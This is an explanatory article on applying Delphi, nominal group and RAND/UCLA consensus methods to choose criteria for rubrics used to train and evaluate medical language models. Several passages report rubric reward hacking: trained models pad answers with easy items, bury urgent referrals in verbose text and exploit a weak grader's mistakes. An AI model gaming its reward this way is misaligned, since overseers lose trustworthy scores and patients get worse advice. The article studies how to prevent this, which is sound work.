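# Using Delphi and other formal consensus methods to choose the criteria of AI training rubrics

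## What a training rubric is, and why choosing its criteria needs a method

A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, that a person or program uses to score an answer. Each criterion is one checkable statement that the answer meets or fails, such as "advises emergency care for chest pain with breathlessness". Language model developers use rubrics to test finished models, and increasingly to train new ones, on tasks like medical advice where no program can check an answer the way a test suite checks code. In training, the rubric score becomes the reward, the number the model is trained to increase.

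Often one expert chooses a rubric's criteria, or a language model drafts them and an expert reviews the drafts. Medicine has older, more formal procedures for finding out which statements a group of experts will agree with. The best known are the Delphi method (repeated anonymous questionnaires), the nominal group technique (a structured meeting that ends in a private vote) and the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method (private ratings before and after a moderated meeting). Whether these methods suit a rubric depends on what the rubric does during training.

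### From prompt to reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) described a training loop that later work has mostly kept. Each prompt has its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, and the model in training writes 16 answers to it. A grader, which can be a language model or a person, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. The paper used GPT-4o-mini as the grader. A formula turns the grader's verdicts into one number per answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The medical training set held about 20,000 prompts, so people could check only a small fraction of the verdicts.

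The formula is a weighted average:

**reward = (sum of weight × satisfaction) ÷ (sum of weights)**

Satisfaction is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by label: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones, and 0.9 for pitfalls, which they worded as things the answer avoids.

Suppose a parent writes that a two-month-old baby has a fever, and the rubric has three criteria:

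- sends the baby for urgent medical assessment (weight 1.0)
- asks how high the temperature is and how the parent measured it (0.7)
- reminds the parent to keep offering feeds (0.3)

The weights add up to 2.0. An answer with the referral and the reminder scores (1.0 + 0.3) ÷ 2.0 = 0.65. An answer with the referral alone scores 1.0 ÷ 2.0 = 0.50. An answer that asks about the thermometer and mentions feeds, but never sends the baby to a doctor, also scores (0.7 + 0.3) ÷ 2.0 = 0.50, so training with these weights would not favor the referral alone over this answer.

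Developers vary how they score and use rubrics. *APTER* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula as a reward for medical question answering. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) allows a criterion to be partly met, with a value between 0 and 1, and uses the score to evaluate software that writes clinical notes rather than to train a model. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single overall rating, which did somewhat better than the sum. The grader still works from the list in that version, so developers still have to decide what belongs on it.

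### What depends on the choice of criteria

A model trained this way is rewarded only for what the list names. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how this can affect medical answers. They trained a model with a strong grader, then had three frontier models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. The three preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

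The mix of criteria in the rubrics may explain why. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, while 8.6% went to checking that statements were true or that something unwanted was absent. Over training, the share of presence criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. This evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges, and the judges were language models. But it fits the ordinary experience of writing a checklist, where it is easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong.

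*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal but attributed it to a different cause. Training a small model on medical rubrics raised its score on the kind of criteria it trained on from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria, written by practising clinicians and kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers also made hand-picked types of edits to 300 answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more concrete item raised it by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it. Adding a needless high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion forbade it.

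The paper attributes the loss to summing, which lets an answer make up for a missed decision with easy extras. Keeping the criteria word for word but grouping them, so that a whole group had to hold before any of it counted, recovered about a third of the loss. That is a real objection to treating the choice of criteria as the whole problem. But the full method reached only 36.8 on the clinicians' criteria, far below the untrained model, a gap the paper attributes to a trade-off with coverage. The full method also adds "failure clauses", such as one against delaying urgent care, which are in effect new criteria covering things the old list left out.

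Having experts write the rubrics does not settle the matter either. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on the same prompts with rubrics from different sources, then tested them on HealthBench, a collection of clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics. Training with human-written rubrics gave a score of 34.8%, about the same as the 35.9% from rubrics that a language model wrote using reference answers. Model-written rubrics made without reference answers gave 32.0%. Because HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, it could easily have missed the kind of damage that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

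### Four ways of choosing criteria

The least formal way to choose criteria is to have one person write them. Shah and colleagues had 20 clinicians write rubrics for 823 cases, with two clinicians working independently on each case. A rubric passed if it scored the note its author liked best above the one they liked least in all three scoring runs. This is a sensible check that the rubric captures its author's judgement, but it can't show that anyone else shares that judgement. The two clinicians' rubrics for a case often ranked the same notes differently.

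The next step up is to add a reviewer. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), seven specialists wrote the criteria, other physicians verified the evidence behind them, and doctors with a direct conflict of interest over a criterion took no part in the final ruling on it. For *Baichuan-M2* (2025), a medical model, language models drafted candidate criteria, and in-house clinicians selected from them and gave each chosen criterion a weight between −10 and 10. Language models then used the selection as seed data for a much larger set, so one clinician's choice could influence many other criteria. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) comes a little closer to a formal method, because three radiation oncologists settled the clinical targets through "consensus discussion".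 Discussion can catch many mistakes, but without a voting rule the most senior or most stubborn participant may decide the outcome.

A keep-or-delete vote is one such rule. For example, three experts might vote on every draft criterion and keep those that get at least two votes. The rule is quick and anyone can repeat it, but it doesn't record how strongly the experts support a criterion, and it treats a bare majority the same as unanimity. Speed matters when the list is long. Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) report over 60,000 criteria for simulated consultations in *MedDialogRubrics*. Language models drafted the criteria, and clinical experts then reviewed and filtered them.

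The most formal option is a structured panel, in which several experts rate every candidate criterion on a scale under rules set in advance. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety benchmark for medical AI, comes close. Several board-certified specialists used a scale adapted from the RAND/UCLA method to rate how far the benefit of each possible action in a case, such as ordering a urine culture, outweighed its harm.

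The more often a criterion recurs, the more formal the method for choosing it can be. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, attaches 30 criteria to each of 2,500 cases, which makes 75,000 entries. Some come from a bank of 73 shared criteria, which apply to many prompts and cover matters such as safety and communication. Roughly 42% are unique to one case. A panel could carefully rate the 73 shared criteria, but nobody is going to convene one to rate every case-specific criterion in a set that size.

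### The same problem in clinical guidelines

Medical guideline developers faced this difficulty decades earlier. A randomised trial reports an average effect in the patients it enrolled, but the patient a doctor sees is often older, has a second disease, or has already tried the standard drug. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) explains that the method was developed because trials are often missing or too coarse for the range of patients doctors see, and doctors have to decide anyway. The method therefore combines the available evidence with the collective judgement of experts, one kind of patient at a time. A rubric writer is in much the same position, because there will be no trial of whether an answer to this particular worried parent should mention feeds.

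The Delphi method is the oldest of the three. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) traces it to the late 1940s and early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, an American non-profit research organisation, where researchers wanted better forecasts of technology and war. The work was classified, and no journal described the method until 1963. From the 1980s, it was used most heavily in medicine. The nominal group technique was in use by the 1970s, when RAND researchers were modifying it by putting an anonymous ranking before the meeting. The RAND/UCLA method came out of a mid-1980s study by RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles, of how often doctors overused or underused medical procedures.

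In all three methods, participants judge privately, learn what the others think through a structured process, and have their judgements combined by a stated rule. The methods differ mainly in how participants exchange views and in what counts as a result.

| | Delphi method | Nominal group technique | RAND/UCLA method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the list** | Panel's suggestions or organisers' draft | Ideas participants write alone at the meeting | Organisers' patient scenarios, with a literature review |
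| **Exchange** | Anonymous written summaries between rounds | Face-to-face discussion | Moderated meeting between two private ratings |
| **Rule for the result** | Statistical summary, often with a threshold | Combined private ranks or ratings | Median on a 1 to 9 scale, unless ratings spread too widely |
| **Agreement** | Usually the aim | Not required | Not required |

Fitch and colleagues object to calling their own procedure a consensus method, because it is designed to detect whether experts agree, not to make them agree. This is useful for choosing rubric criteria. A criterion that specialists still disagree about after discussion is a doubtful basis for training, and a procedure that pressed them to agree would hide the disagreement.

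### Carrying the method over to a rubric

The clinical terms translate fairly directly to rubrics. In a RAND/UCLA study, the panel reads a patient scenario, such as severe angina despite full medication, two diseased coronary vessels, a strongly positive stress test and low to moderate surgical risk. It then rates a procedure for that patient, such as an operation to restore blood flow to the heart. For a rubric, the scenario is the prompt and the procedure is the behaviour that a criterion rewards. The panel judges whether, for this prompt, the behaviour's benefit exceeds its harm by enough to make it worthwhile. A scenario broad enough to cover many patients corresponds to a class of prompts that share a criterion.

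The method's early use was even more like grading with a rubric, because it scored finished work against a list. Before anyone built decision aids from the ratings, RAND researchers applied them to the records of patients who had already had a procedure, to count how many operations had been inappropriate.

Under the clinical definition, panellists judge a procedure "exclusive of cost", meaning money, but people choosing rubric criteria have to count the nearest equivalent in a written answer, which is the reader's time. Most pieces of advice look worth including when considered one at a time, but an answer that includes them all may be too long to use in an emergency. The heavy loss of conciseness that Mahmoud and colleagues measured is a reason to consider length when rating criteria.

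The larger mismatch is that training has no step at which anyone applies the list with a clinician's judgment. A clinician departs from a guideline when it does not fit the patient, and she fills in what it leaves out because she knows medicine and wants the patient to recover. Training raises the score in whatever way is easiest, and when an important decision and a routine reminder carry equal weight, the reminder is usually the easier way to gain points. The model also learns to gain points from the grader's mistakes. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with a weak grader, a panel of stronger graders checked the criteria the model was newly credited with meeting, and unanimously rejected 39% of those credits early in training and 65% later. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

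Experts can be right about every criterion and still not know what a model trained on the whole list will write. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the researchers' rubric-trained model answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case. One of them was that the referral should not be buried in verbose text.

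## Drafting the list of candidate criteria

A panel can only rate the criteria on its list. If nobody drafts a criterion saying that the referral for a feverish baby should come near the top of the answer, the rubric will still reward an answer that puts it further down, however carefully nine paediatricians rate the other items. The RAND/UCLA method lets panellists revise the list at their meeting, but they mostly discuss what the organisers sent them. The clinical methods therefore have procedures for drafting the list as well as for rating it.

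### The evidence summary and the grid of cases

RAND/UCLA organisers begin with a literature review, which they send to the panellists along with the list. Fitch and colleagues explain that the review lets everyone rate from the same evidence, and that a particular study can sometimes settle a disagreement at the meeting. The review includes weaker studies than a strict systematic review would, because it must cover questions that no trial has answered. The reviewers note each study's design, tabulate results side by side where they can, and point out where studies conflict. A review started from scratch takes at least six months. Few rubric developers could spend that long, but a page or two for each medical topic, with the current recommendations and the studies behind them, would serve the same two purposes.

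While the review is under way, clinicians who know the procedure draw up the list of patient scenarios with researchers who know the method. The manual's main example is a Spanish panel from 1996 on coronary revascularisation, which means restoring blood flow to the heart by bypass surgery or balloon angioplasty. Its list has a chapter for each main way patients present, such as chronic stable angina or a recent heart attack. Six further variables describe the patient:

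| Variable | Categories |
|---|---|
| Coronary disease | Six grades, from the left main artery down to a single lesser vessel |
| Angina | Mild or moderate; severe |
| Ejection fraction (share of blood the left ventricle pumps out per beat) | Above 50%; 30–50%; 20–30% |
| Stress test | Positive; negative; indeterminate or not done |
| Drug treatment | Optimal; suboptimal |
| Surgical risk | Low or moderate; high |

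A chapter that used every combination would have 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 432 scenarios. Past lists have run from about 200 scenarios to over 3,000, and Fitch and colleagues put the practical limit at around 2,000. Organisers therefore leave out combinations that wouldn't affect the decision. For example, if ejection fraction makes no difference once the left main artery is diseased, they ask for one rating instead of three. When they are unsure whether a variable matters, they keep it, because they can easily merge its categories later if the first ratings show that nobody took it into account.

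The manual also requires that no patient fit two scenarios and that one judgement suit every patient within a scenario. The second requirement is more useful for rubrics. Someone drafting fever criteria from memory will probably write "advises urgent assessment" with a young baby in mind. With a grid that crosses the child's age with warning signs, the drafter must also consider whether the criterion holds for a four-year-old who is drinking and playing normally. If it doesn't, the criterion needs a condition.

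Panellists receive definitions with the list, because those who understand "high surgical risk" differently would be rating different patients. A Dutch team studying treatments for an enlarged prostate also held a "round zero" meeting, where the panel agreed on which patients, treatments and measurements to include before rating anything. The first ratings then showed very little disagreement, though this may be partly because all the panellists were urologists.

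### The nominal group technique

A grid helps to sort cases, but somebody still has to think of the behaviours a good answer should show. The nominal group technique (Delbecq and Van de Ven, 1971) is a way to collect these behaviours from experts at a meeting. *Consensus methods for medical and health services research* (Jones and Hunter, 1995) describes a highly structured session, usually with 9 to 12 participants, while Charles Darwin University (2020) recommends groups of 5 to 10. "Nominal" means that the participants are a group in name only, and they work on the first step as if they were alone.

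1. **Silent writing.** The moderator poses one question, and each person writes down ideas without talking.
2. **Round-robin listing.** Each person in turn reads out one idea, which the moderator writes on a flip chart. They keep going round the table until nobody has anything to add.
3. **Clarification.** The group discusses what each idea means, and similar ideas go together.
4. **Private voting.** Each person ranks or rates the ideas, and the moderator combines the results.

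The HTA Glossary, a reference work on health technology assessment, describes the nominal group technique as including a literature review before the meeting and a second ranking after the group has seen and discussed the first.

To see how a tally works, suppose five clinicians meet to choose criteria for one prompt, in which a woman who has had burning when she urinates for two days asks whether she can take amoxicillin left over from last year. They list five candidate criteria, and each clinician privately gives 3 points to the most important, 2 to the next and 1 to the third.

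| Candidate criterion | Points from each clinician | Total | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her not to start the leftover amoxicillin | 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Names fever, pain in the side or vomiting as reasons for same-day care | 2, 2, 1, 2, 2 | 9 | 5 |
| Asks whether she could be pregnant | 1, 0, 2, 1, 3 | 7 | 4 |
| Asks about penicillin allergy | 0, 1, 0, 3, 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Suggests drinking more water | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

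The first two criteria tie on points, but all five clinicians voted for the warning signs and only three for the amoxicillin. The total doesn't show whether the other two think the amoxicillin advice is wrong or just less urgent. Ranking was designed for choosing priorities, where picking one thing means giving up another, but a rubric can hold all four criteria that drew votes. In drafting, the vote is therefore best used to order the list and to question items nobody supports. The decision about each criterion can wait until it is rated on its own merits.

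A nominal group of a dozen people will miss things that a different dozen would have raised. Each meeting also takes long preparation and can handle only one topic, according to the University of Udine's *Nominal Group Technique (NGT)*. A developer with forty topics would therefore need about forty meetings. To catch what one group misses, Charles Darwin University suggests repeating the exercise with new groups until they stop producing new ideas. A developer can also consult more people before and after the meeting. Vella, Goldfrad and colleagues (2000), in *Use of consensus development to establish national research priorities in critical care*, collected topics through a national survey, took them to a nominal group of 10, and then ran a second survey to test whether the group's views were representative.

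The clarification step creates a second set of problems. Someone, usually the moderator, has to decide which ideas are similar. Merging "asks whether she could be pregnant" and "asks about kidney disease" into "takes a relevant history" shortens the list but loses two checkable ideas. The safest course is to let the people who proposed the ideas veto a merger, and to keep the original wording on file.

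The American public health agency CDC (2018) recommends the nominal group technique because it prevents one person from dominating the discussion. The silent writing and the round robin probably do prevent this, but Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, reported that even slight negativity could significantly sway the final vote. A private ballot doesn't help much if a sceptical remark has already changed participants' minds.

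The benefit of this structure is less clear than its popularity suggests. In an experiment by Kramer and colleagues, nominal groups made no better decisions than brainstorming groups or untrained groups, although members of the nominal and brainstorming groups were more satisfied and thought they had communicated better. This result may not apply to drafting meetings, which are meant to produce ideas rather than decisions. Burton, summarizing the research up to 1987, concluded that the choice among nominal groups, Delphi, brainstorming and ordinary discussion should depend on the problem, the group and the participants. This evidence gives little reason to prefer either nominal groups or Delphi as a source of candidate criteria, so practical matters, such as whether the experts can meet, may reasonably decide the choice.

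### Other places to find candidates

A Delphi study can begin with an open round, in which the organisers ask a question and panellists write in the criteria they think of. Jones and Hunter point out that questionnaires reach a large group cheaply and with few geographical limits, so this is a good way to hear from rural doctors or from specialists in rare diseases. The drawback is that nobody can ask a contributor what she meant, and panellists can't prompt ideas in each other. The organisers also merge the criteria themselves, out of the contributors' sight. International panels also use terminology inconsistently, a problem that Beaufils, Dejour and colleagues (2023), in *ESSKA consensus initiative*, call the "Babel" syndrome.

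Extracting criteria from published guidelines is quicker, and each criterion comes with its evidence. But guidelines are written for a clinician who can examine the patient, and they tend to offer little guidance on the conversation, such as which question to ask first or what a frightened parent needs to read in the opening sentence. Beaufils and colleagues describe how ESSKA, a European society of knee surgeons and sports medicine specialists, avoids a list that merely mirrors the literature. One subgroup writes the questions that practitioners need answered, whether or not anyone has studied them. A second subgroup then searches the literature for those questions. Each resulting statement is graded from A, for strong scientific support, to D, for expert opinion. Rubric developers could copy the grades with little effort, and panellists would know which criteria rest on trials and which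 on expert opinion.

Language models can produce candidate criteria much faster than a meeting can. NOHARM pooled possible actions from eight models. Using several models guards against the quirks of any one, but they have learned from much the same text and can easily omit the same things. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) warns that synthetic material may miss what practitioners want unless expert judgement grounds it. Gunjal and colleagues' comparison suggested that a reference answer gives a model a firmer basis for writing criteria, but criteria taken from one answer also inherit that answer's view of the problem. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft test of how well AI systems read office documents, addressed this for part of its material by having experts from one organisation write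 the questions and answers, and experts from another write the criteria.

Criticising a real answer is often easier than imagining a good one, which all of the sources above require. Ling and colleagues showed finance professionals three model-written company briefings side by side. The professionals picked the best and wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it, typically in less than five minutes per question. In two survey rounds, 411 professionals wrote 3,853 critiques covering 520 questions, and the researchers derived rubrics from the critiques. They also had a language model revise the briefings, guided either by the written critiques or by the votes alone. In a blind test, 100 other professionals preferred both kinds of revision to the original favourites. Written critiques led to more improvements grounded in the subject, while revision from votes alone was better at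 removing irrelevant material.

That result supports using expert feedback to improve answers. It is only indirect evidence about the rubrics, because the blind test did not compare them with rubrics from another source. Still, Mahmoud and colleagues found that criteria about what an answer should leave out are scarce, and experts are more likely to ask for such criteria when they are reviewing a bloated answer than when they have no answer to look at. A weakness of this approach is that reviewers can only point out mistakes in the answers they see.

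Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, tested the extraction step by having a language model infer a rubric from comments that reviewers had attached to particular passages. A model then used the rubric to predict what reviewers wrote about other passages, and wrong predictions guided revisions that added, split, rewrote or merged criteria. On new documents, the predicted comments scored an average of 2.90 out of 10 for similarity to the real ones when the model had no rubric, 4.66 with the first inferred rubric and 4.93 after refinement. Giving the model similar past comments instead of a rubric produced a score of 3.97.

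The average somewhat overstates how well the method works. In seven of the nine tasks, the researchers had generated the comments from existing rubrics, so there was already a clear set of criteria to recover. On the two tasks with naturally written comments, the gain over using no rubric was smaller, from 3.00 to 3.42 for research proposals and from 7.98 to 8.71 for essays. A developer who already has clinicians' comments on model answers should search them for candidate criteria, but shouldn't expect to find the whole list there. The format of the learned criteria is worth copying in any case. Each has a description of when it applies, what it requires and how it differs from similar criteria, along with an example.

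### Turning vague statements into checkable criteria

Whatever their source, some candidate criteria will be as vague as "gives safe advice on antibiotics". Any panel would rate that highly, but the rating would be nearly useless because each panellist would have a different answer in mind. The grader would have to decide what "safe" means for every answer it scores.

The way to rewrite such a statement is to ask what a clinician would need to see in an answer before calling it safe, and what would make her call it unsafe. For the woman with the leftover amoxicillin, this might give:

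- tells her not to start the leftover amoxicillin before a clinician or pharmacist has advised her
- asks whether she could be pregnant
- asks whether she is allergic to penicillin
- names fever, pain in the side or vomiting as a reason to be seen the same day
- does not give her a dose for the leftover tablets

A grader can check each of these criteria from the answer alone. Panellists can also disagree about them separately. For example, one might object that the allergy question is pointless once the answer has ruled out amoxicillin.

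Shaik and colleagues' 120 expert-level questions have 5,414 criteria, about 45 each. They found that experts reliably wrote correct answers but needed several attempts to break those answers into separate, unambiguous claims. In their review loop, a language model first flags suspect criteria and gives a short reason for each flag. An expert then chooses to keep, modify, split, merge or delete each flagged criterion. Finally, an independent reviewer reruns the check on the revised list and resolves any remaining problems. The flags only show the experts where to look first, and no criterion is changed automatically. Most rubrics needed two or three passes.

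Applied to the antibiotic rubric, the five decisions might look like this:

| Decision | Draft | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | "Tells her not to start the leftover amoxicillin", flagged for repeating the prompt | Unchanged, because the prompt mentions the drug but not the advice |
| Modify | "Mentions warning signs" | "Names fever, pain in the side or vomiting as a reason to be seen the same day" |
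| Split | "Asks about pregnancy and penicillin allergy" | Two criteria |
| Merge | "Suggests asking a pharmacist"; "Suggests asking a doctor" | "Suggests asking a pharmacist or a doctor" |
| Delete | "Notes that she has amoxicillin at home" | Removed, because she said so herself |

Merging criteria can bring back the problem that splitting removes. One of the benchmark's examples merges a criterion about untrusted devices and one about unmanaged devices into a requirement that "untrusted or unmanaged devices" have restricted access. It is unclear whether an answer that restricts only unmanaged devices should pass. In the pharmacist example, either suggestion is enough, so the "or" is harmless. Two criteria should stay separate when an answer ought to cover both.

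Compound criteria can make a panel appear divided when its members agree completely on each part. Suppose nine panellists would all rate "asks about pregnancy" 9 and "recommends cranberry juice" 2. The combined criterion "asks about pregnancy and recommends cranberry juice" may get 9s from those who care most about the first half, 2s from those annoyed by the second, and 5s from those who split the difference. Under RAND/UCLA rules, the item could then be classified as "uncertain".

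The second is the grader. Shaik and colleagues tell their grader to fail a criterion that an answer only partly meets, unless the wording allows for partial success. An answer that asks about pregnancy but doesn't recommend the juice would get no points. If the rubric is used as a training reward, the model can earn the points only by recommending the juice, so training pushes it towards advice that every panellist rejected. A grader that passed half-met criteria would avoid this, but it would also credit an answer that recommends the juice without asking about pregnancy.

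Splitting a criterion can also increase its topic's total weight. If one criterion becomes four and each keeps the original weight, that topic counts for four times as much, which can worsen the summing problem that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* identified. Weights should therefore be set after the splitting is finished. Criteria that depend on one another need attention at the same stage. Shaik and colleagues observed that one wrong figure early in an answer could make it fail several later criteria that built on that figure.

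One of the benchmark's rules does not transfer well to training. Shaik and colleagues delete criteria about presentation, such as whether an answer opens with an introductory paragraph, because they hold that such requirements belong in the prompt. That makes sense for testing whether a system has understood a document, but patients don't write formatting instructions, so the rubric has to include them. Criteria about bullet points can go, but one requiring the referral to appear in the first few sentences should stay on the list for the panel to rate.

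Graders will still disagree on some carefully worded criteria. The benchmark has three language models grade each criterion and takes the majority verdict, and any two of them matched the full trio on only 78–89% of criteria, partly because one model was stricter than the others. It is sensible to test the draft criteria on a few real answers before the panel sees them, and to rewrite those on which graders disagree. Once the panel has rated a criterion, even a small change of wording may change its meaning, in which case the panellists would have to rate it again.

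## Choosing the panel, and how much the choice changes the result

Once the list is ready, the developer has to decide who will rate it. This choice can determine whether a criterion enters the rubric even when nobody changes their mind about it. Take the woman with the leftover amoxicillin again, and the candidate criterion "advises a urine test before any antibiotic". Suppose urologists favour the test because they see the infections that earlier treatment missed, while general practitioners (GPs) are lukewarm because they treat most such women without one. On the RAND/UCLA scale, a median of 7 or more counts as support and a median of 4 to 6 as uncertain. Two panels with these invented ratings would reach different results:

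| Panel | Urologists' ratings | GPs' ratings | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 urologists, 6 GPs | 8, 8, 7 | 6, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4 | 5 (uncertain) |
| 6 urologists, 3 GPs | 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7 | 6, 5, 4 | 7 (supported) |

### Size, specialties and nomination

Fitch and colleagues recommend 7 to 15 panellists. The earliest RAND panels had nine, which was enough for a range of backgrounds and few enough for everyone to speak at the meeting. Later researchers kept to nine partly because the original statistical definitions assumed that number. The rule for deciding when ratings are too widely spread depends on how many people rated. If organisers invite exactly nine people, one may well not turn up, so they should settle the rule for eight or ten raters in advance.

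The upper limit on panel size comes from the need to hold a meeting, so it doesn't apply to panels that work by questionnaire. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, ran postal groups of about 42 people each alongside face-to-face groups of about 11.

Most RAND/UCLA panels include doctors who perform the procedure under review, doctors in related fields and sometimes primary care doctors, because all of them influence whether a patient gets it. The mix of specialties depends on who makes the decision in a given country. An American panel on coronary revascularisation had three heart surgeons, three cardiologists who perform angioplasty, one who doesn't, and two internists. A Spanish panel on the same topic left out internists because they have no part in the decision in Spain.

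The panel for a rubric should include the people who would normally answer the prompt. A parent asking about a baby's fever would usually reach a GP, a telephone triage nurse or an emergency doctor, so all three belong on the panel, along with one or two paediatricians. A panel of only infectious disease specialists would know more about fever but less about what a parent can do with just a phone and a thermometer.

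Fitch and colleagues suggest asking specialty societies, universities and individuals for nominations, and collecting more names than there are places on the panel. Societies that have nominated panellists are more likely to support the result. The organisers then choose people for their professional standing and freedom from conflicts of interest, and aim for a spread of regions and types of practice. They shouldn't choose people merely because they are easy to reach, which is a temptation for a company with clinicians on its staff. When many candidates are equally suitable, organisers can fix the meeting dates first and take whoever is free, which makes the selection roughly random.

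The manual also advises avoiding domineering people and those with rigid views on the subject. Avoiding domineering people is sensible for any meeting, but excluding people for rigid views is riskier, because the organisers decide whose views count as rigid and could easily remove the disagreement that the method is supposed to detect.

Even a careful invitation list produces a panel of volunteers. Carpenter and colleagues invited people from national random samples in England, but only 5.8% of the GPs and 15.5% of the mental health professionals invited to the face-to-face groups took part. People who give up a day to rate treatments probably differ from those who don't, and inviting people at random can't correct for that. Developers should record how many people they invited and how many accepted.

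### Patients, conveners and moderators

In the 2001 manual, doctors first judge whether a treatment does more good than harm, and patients and payers join later, when cost is considered. In the 2023 manual, Khodyakov and colleagues explain that Delphi organisers now also use the method to consult the people a decision affects, and that expertise has come to include experience as well as technical knowledge.

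Some recent panels have reserved places for patients. *A minimum data set*, a consensus study on spinal cord compression at the neck, required at least one panellist in five to have lived experience of the condition. No more than half could be spinal surgeons, and at least half had to come from outside the study's steering committee. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations*, which used the RAND/UCLA method to rate advice on informed consent, had 5 patient representatives among its 14 panellists.

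Telling clinicians what patients want may not be a substitute for inviting patients onto the panel. In *The impact of patient preferences and costs on the appropriateness*, panellists rated about 450 scenarios for spinal manipulation in chronic low back pain, and the organisers separated the rating changes that followed presentations on preferences and costs from other changes. Among scenarios where other conservative care had failed, the number rated with agreement rose from 104 to 197 at the meeting for reasons other than the presentations, which added one more. Perhaps the clinicians had already taken patients' wishes into account, or a presentation is too weak a way to convey them. The result can't show how patients would have voted as panellists.

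Patients can contribute most on criteria about communication, such as whether the referral appears in the first few sentences. They are less able to judge whether kidney disease should change the choice of antibiotic. The i-CONSENT panel let people skip items outside their knowledge by offering a "Don't know" option, and it left those answers out when counting the raters for each recommendation.

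The manual recommends that the moderator have experience with the method and that newcomers watch a panel before running one. A moderator who suspects that panellists have different patients in mind can read out the agreed definition. Someone who wrote many of the candidate criteria would find it hard to do this impartially.

Letting the model's developers rate the criteria creates a similar problem. Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, found that people whose work is judged by performance criteria are more critical of those criteria than others. Engineers whose model will be scored on a rubric are in much the same position, and they might also favour criteria the model already meets. The developer can convene and pay for the panel, but its staff should not rate the criteria, and an outsider should run the meeting.

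### How specialty changes ratings

*Impact of varying panel membership on ratings of appropriateness in consensus panels* (Coulter, Adams and Shekelle, 1995) compares how two RAND panels from 1990 and 1991 rated spinal manipulation for low back pain. One panel had nine chiropractors, and the other had nine members drawn from both chiropractors and medical doctors. Both followed the usual two rounds. The all-chiropractor panel was more likely to rate manipulation as appropriate, but both panels rated more scenarios inappropriate than appropriate.

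With only one panel of each type, the difference could partly reflect the individuals who happened to serve. Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997), in *Effect of panel composition on physician ratings of appropriateness*, looked for the same effect within a single panel. They compared the final ratings of the three vascular surgeons on a nine-member RAND panel with those of the other six doctors. The panel rated surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous swelling of the body's main artery. Across 782 scenarios, the surgeons' average rating for appropriateness was 5.1 and the others' was 4.5. For necessity, the stricter standard for care that must be offered, the averages across 221 scenarios were 6.8 and 5.8.

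Even a gap of half a point to a point on a nine-point scale matters for items near a cut-off. The gap remained in the final ratings, after the panel had met. The surgeons agreed more closely with their own specialty society's guidelines. Herrin and colleagues concluded that a panel's summary rating can hide marked disagreement between groups of its members.

Fitch and colleagues, citing work by Kahan and others, also report that in mixed panels the doctors who perform a procedure give it the highest average ratings, followed by those in related specialties and then primary care doctors. Hutchings and Raine reviewed 22 studies of differences between individuals within groups and 30 that compared whole groups, and found that practitioners tend to favour procedures they perform. They found little general evidence on the effects of participant characteristics other than specialty, and comparisons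 between countries showed no clear pattern.

The experiment by Carpenter and colleagues is the most controlled of these studies. Its 346 participants were in 20 groups, some with only GPs and others with both GPs and mental health professionals. The participants rated four treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome and chronic back pain. Profession made more difference to the ratings than age or sex. In the statistical model, GPs rated cognitive behavioural therapy for chronic fatigue about 1.2 points lower than mental health professionals did, but rated antidepressants about 0.3 points higher.

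That fits the idea that people favour the treatments they provide, though not perfectly, because GPs were also slightly more favourable to brief psychodynamic therapy, which GPs don't usually provide. In the second round, participants typically moved about 0.3 points towards the group's median for every point they had been away from it. Seeing the group's ratings therefore narrowed the differences, but most of the disagreement remained.

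None of this shows which group is right. Surgeons may rate surgery highly because they earn their living from it, or because they have seen it help patients whom other doctors never see again. Generalists may sometimes be closer to the research evidence than specialists. A mixed panel doesn't resolve that, but Hutchings and Raine favor one because it can take account of a wider range of opinions.

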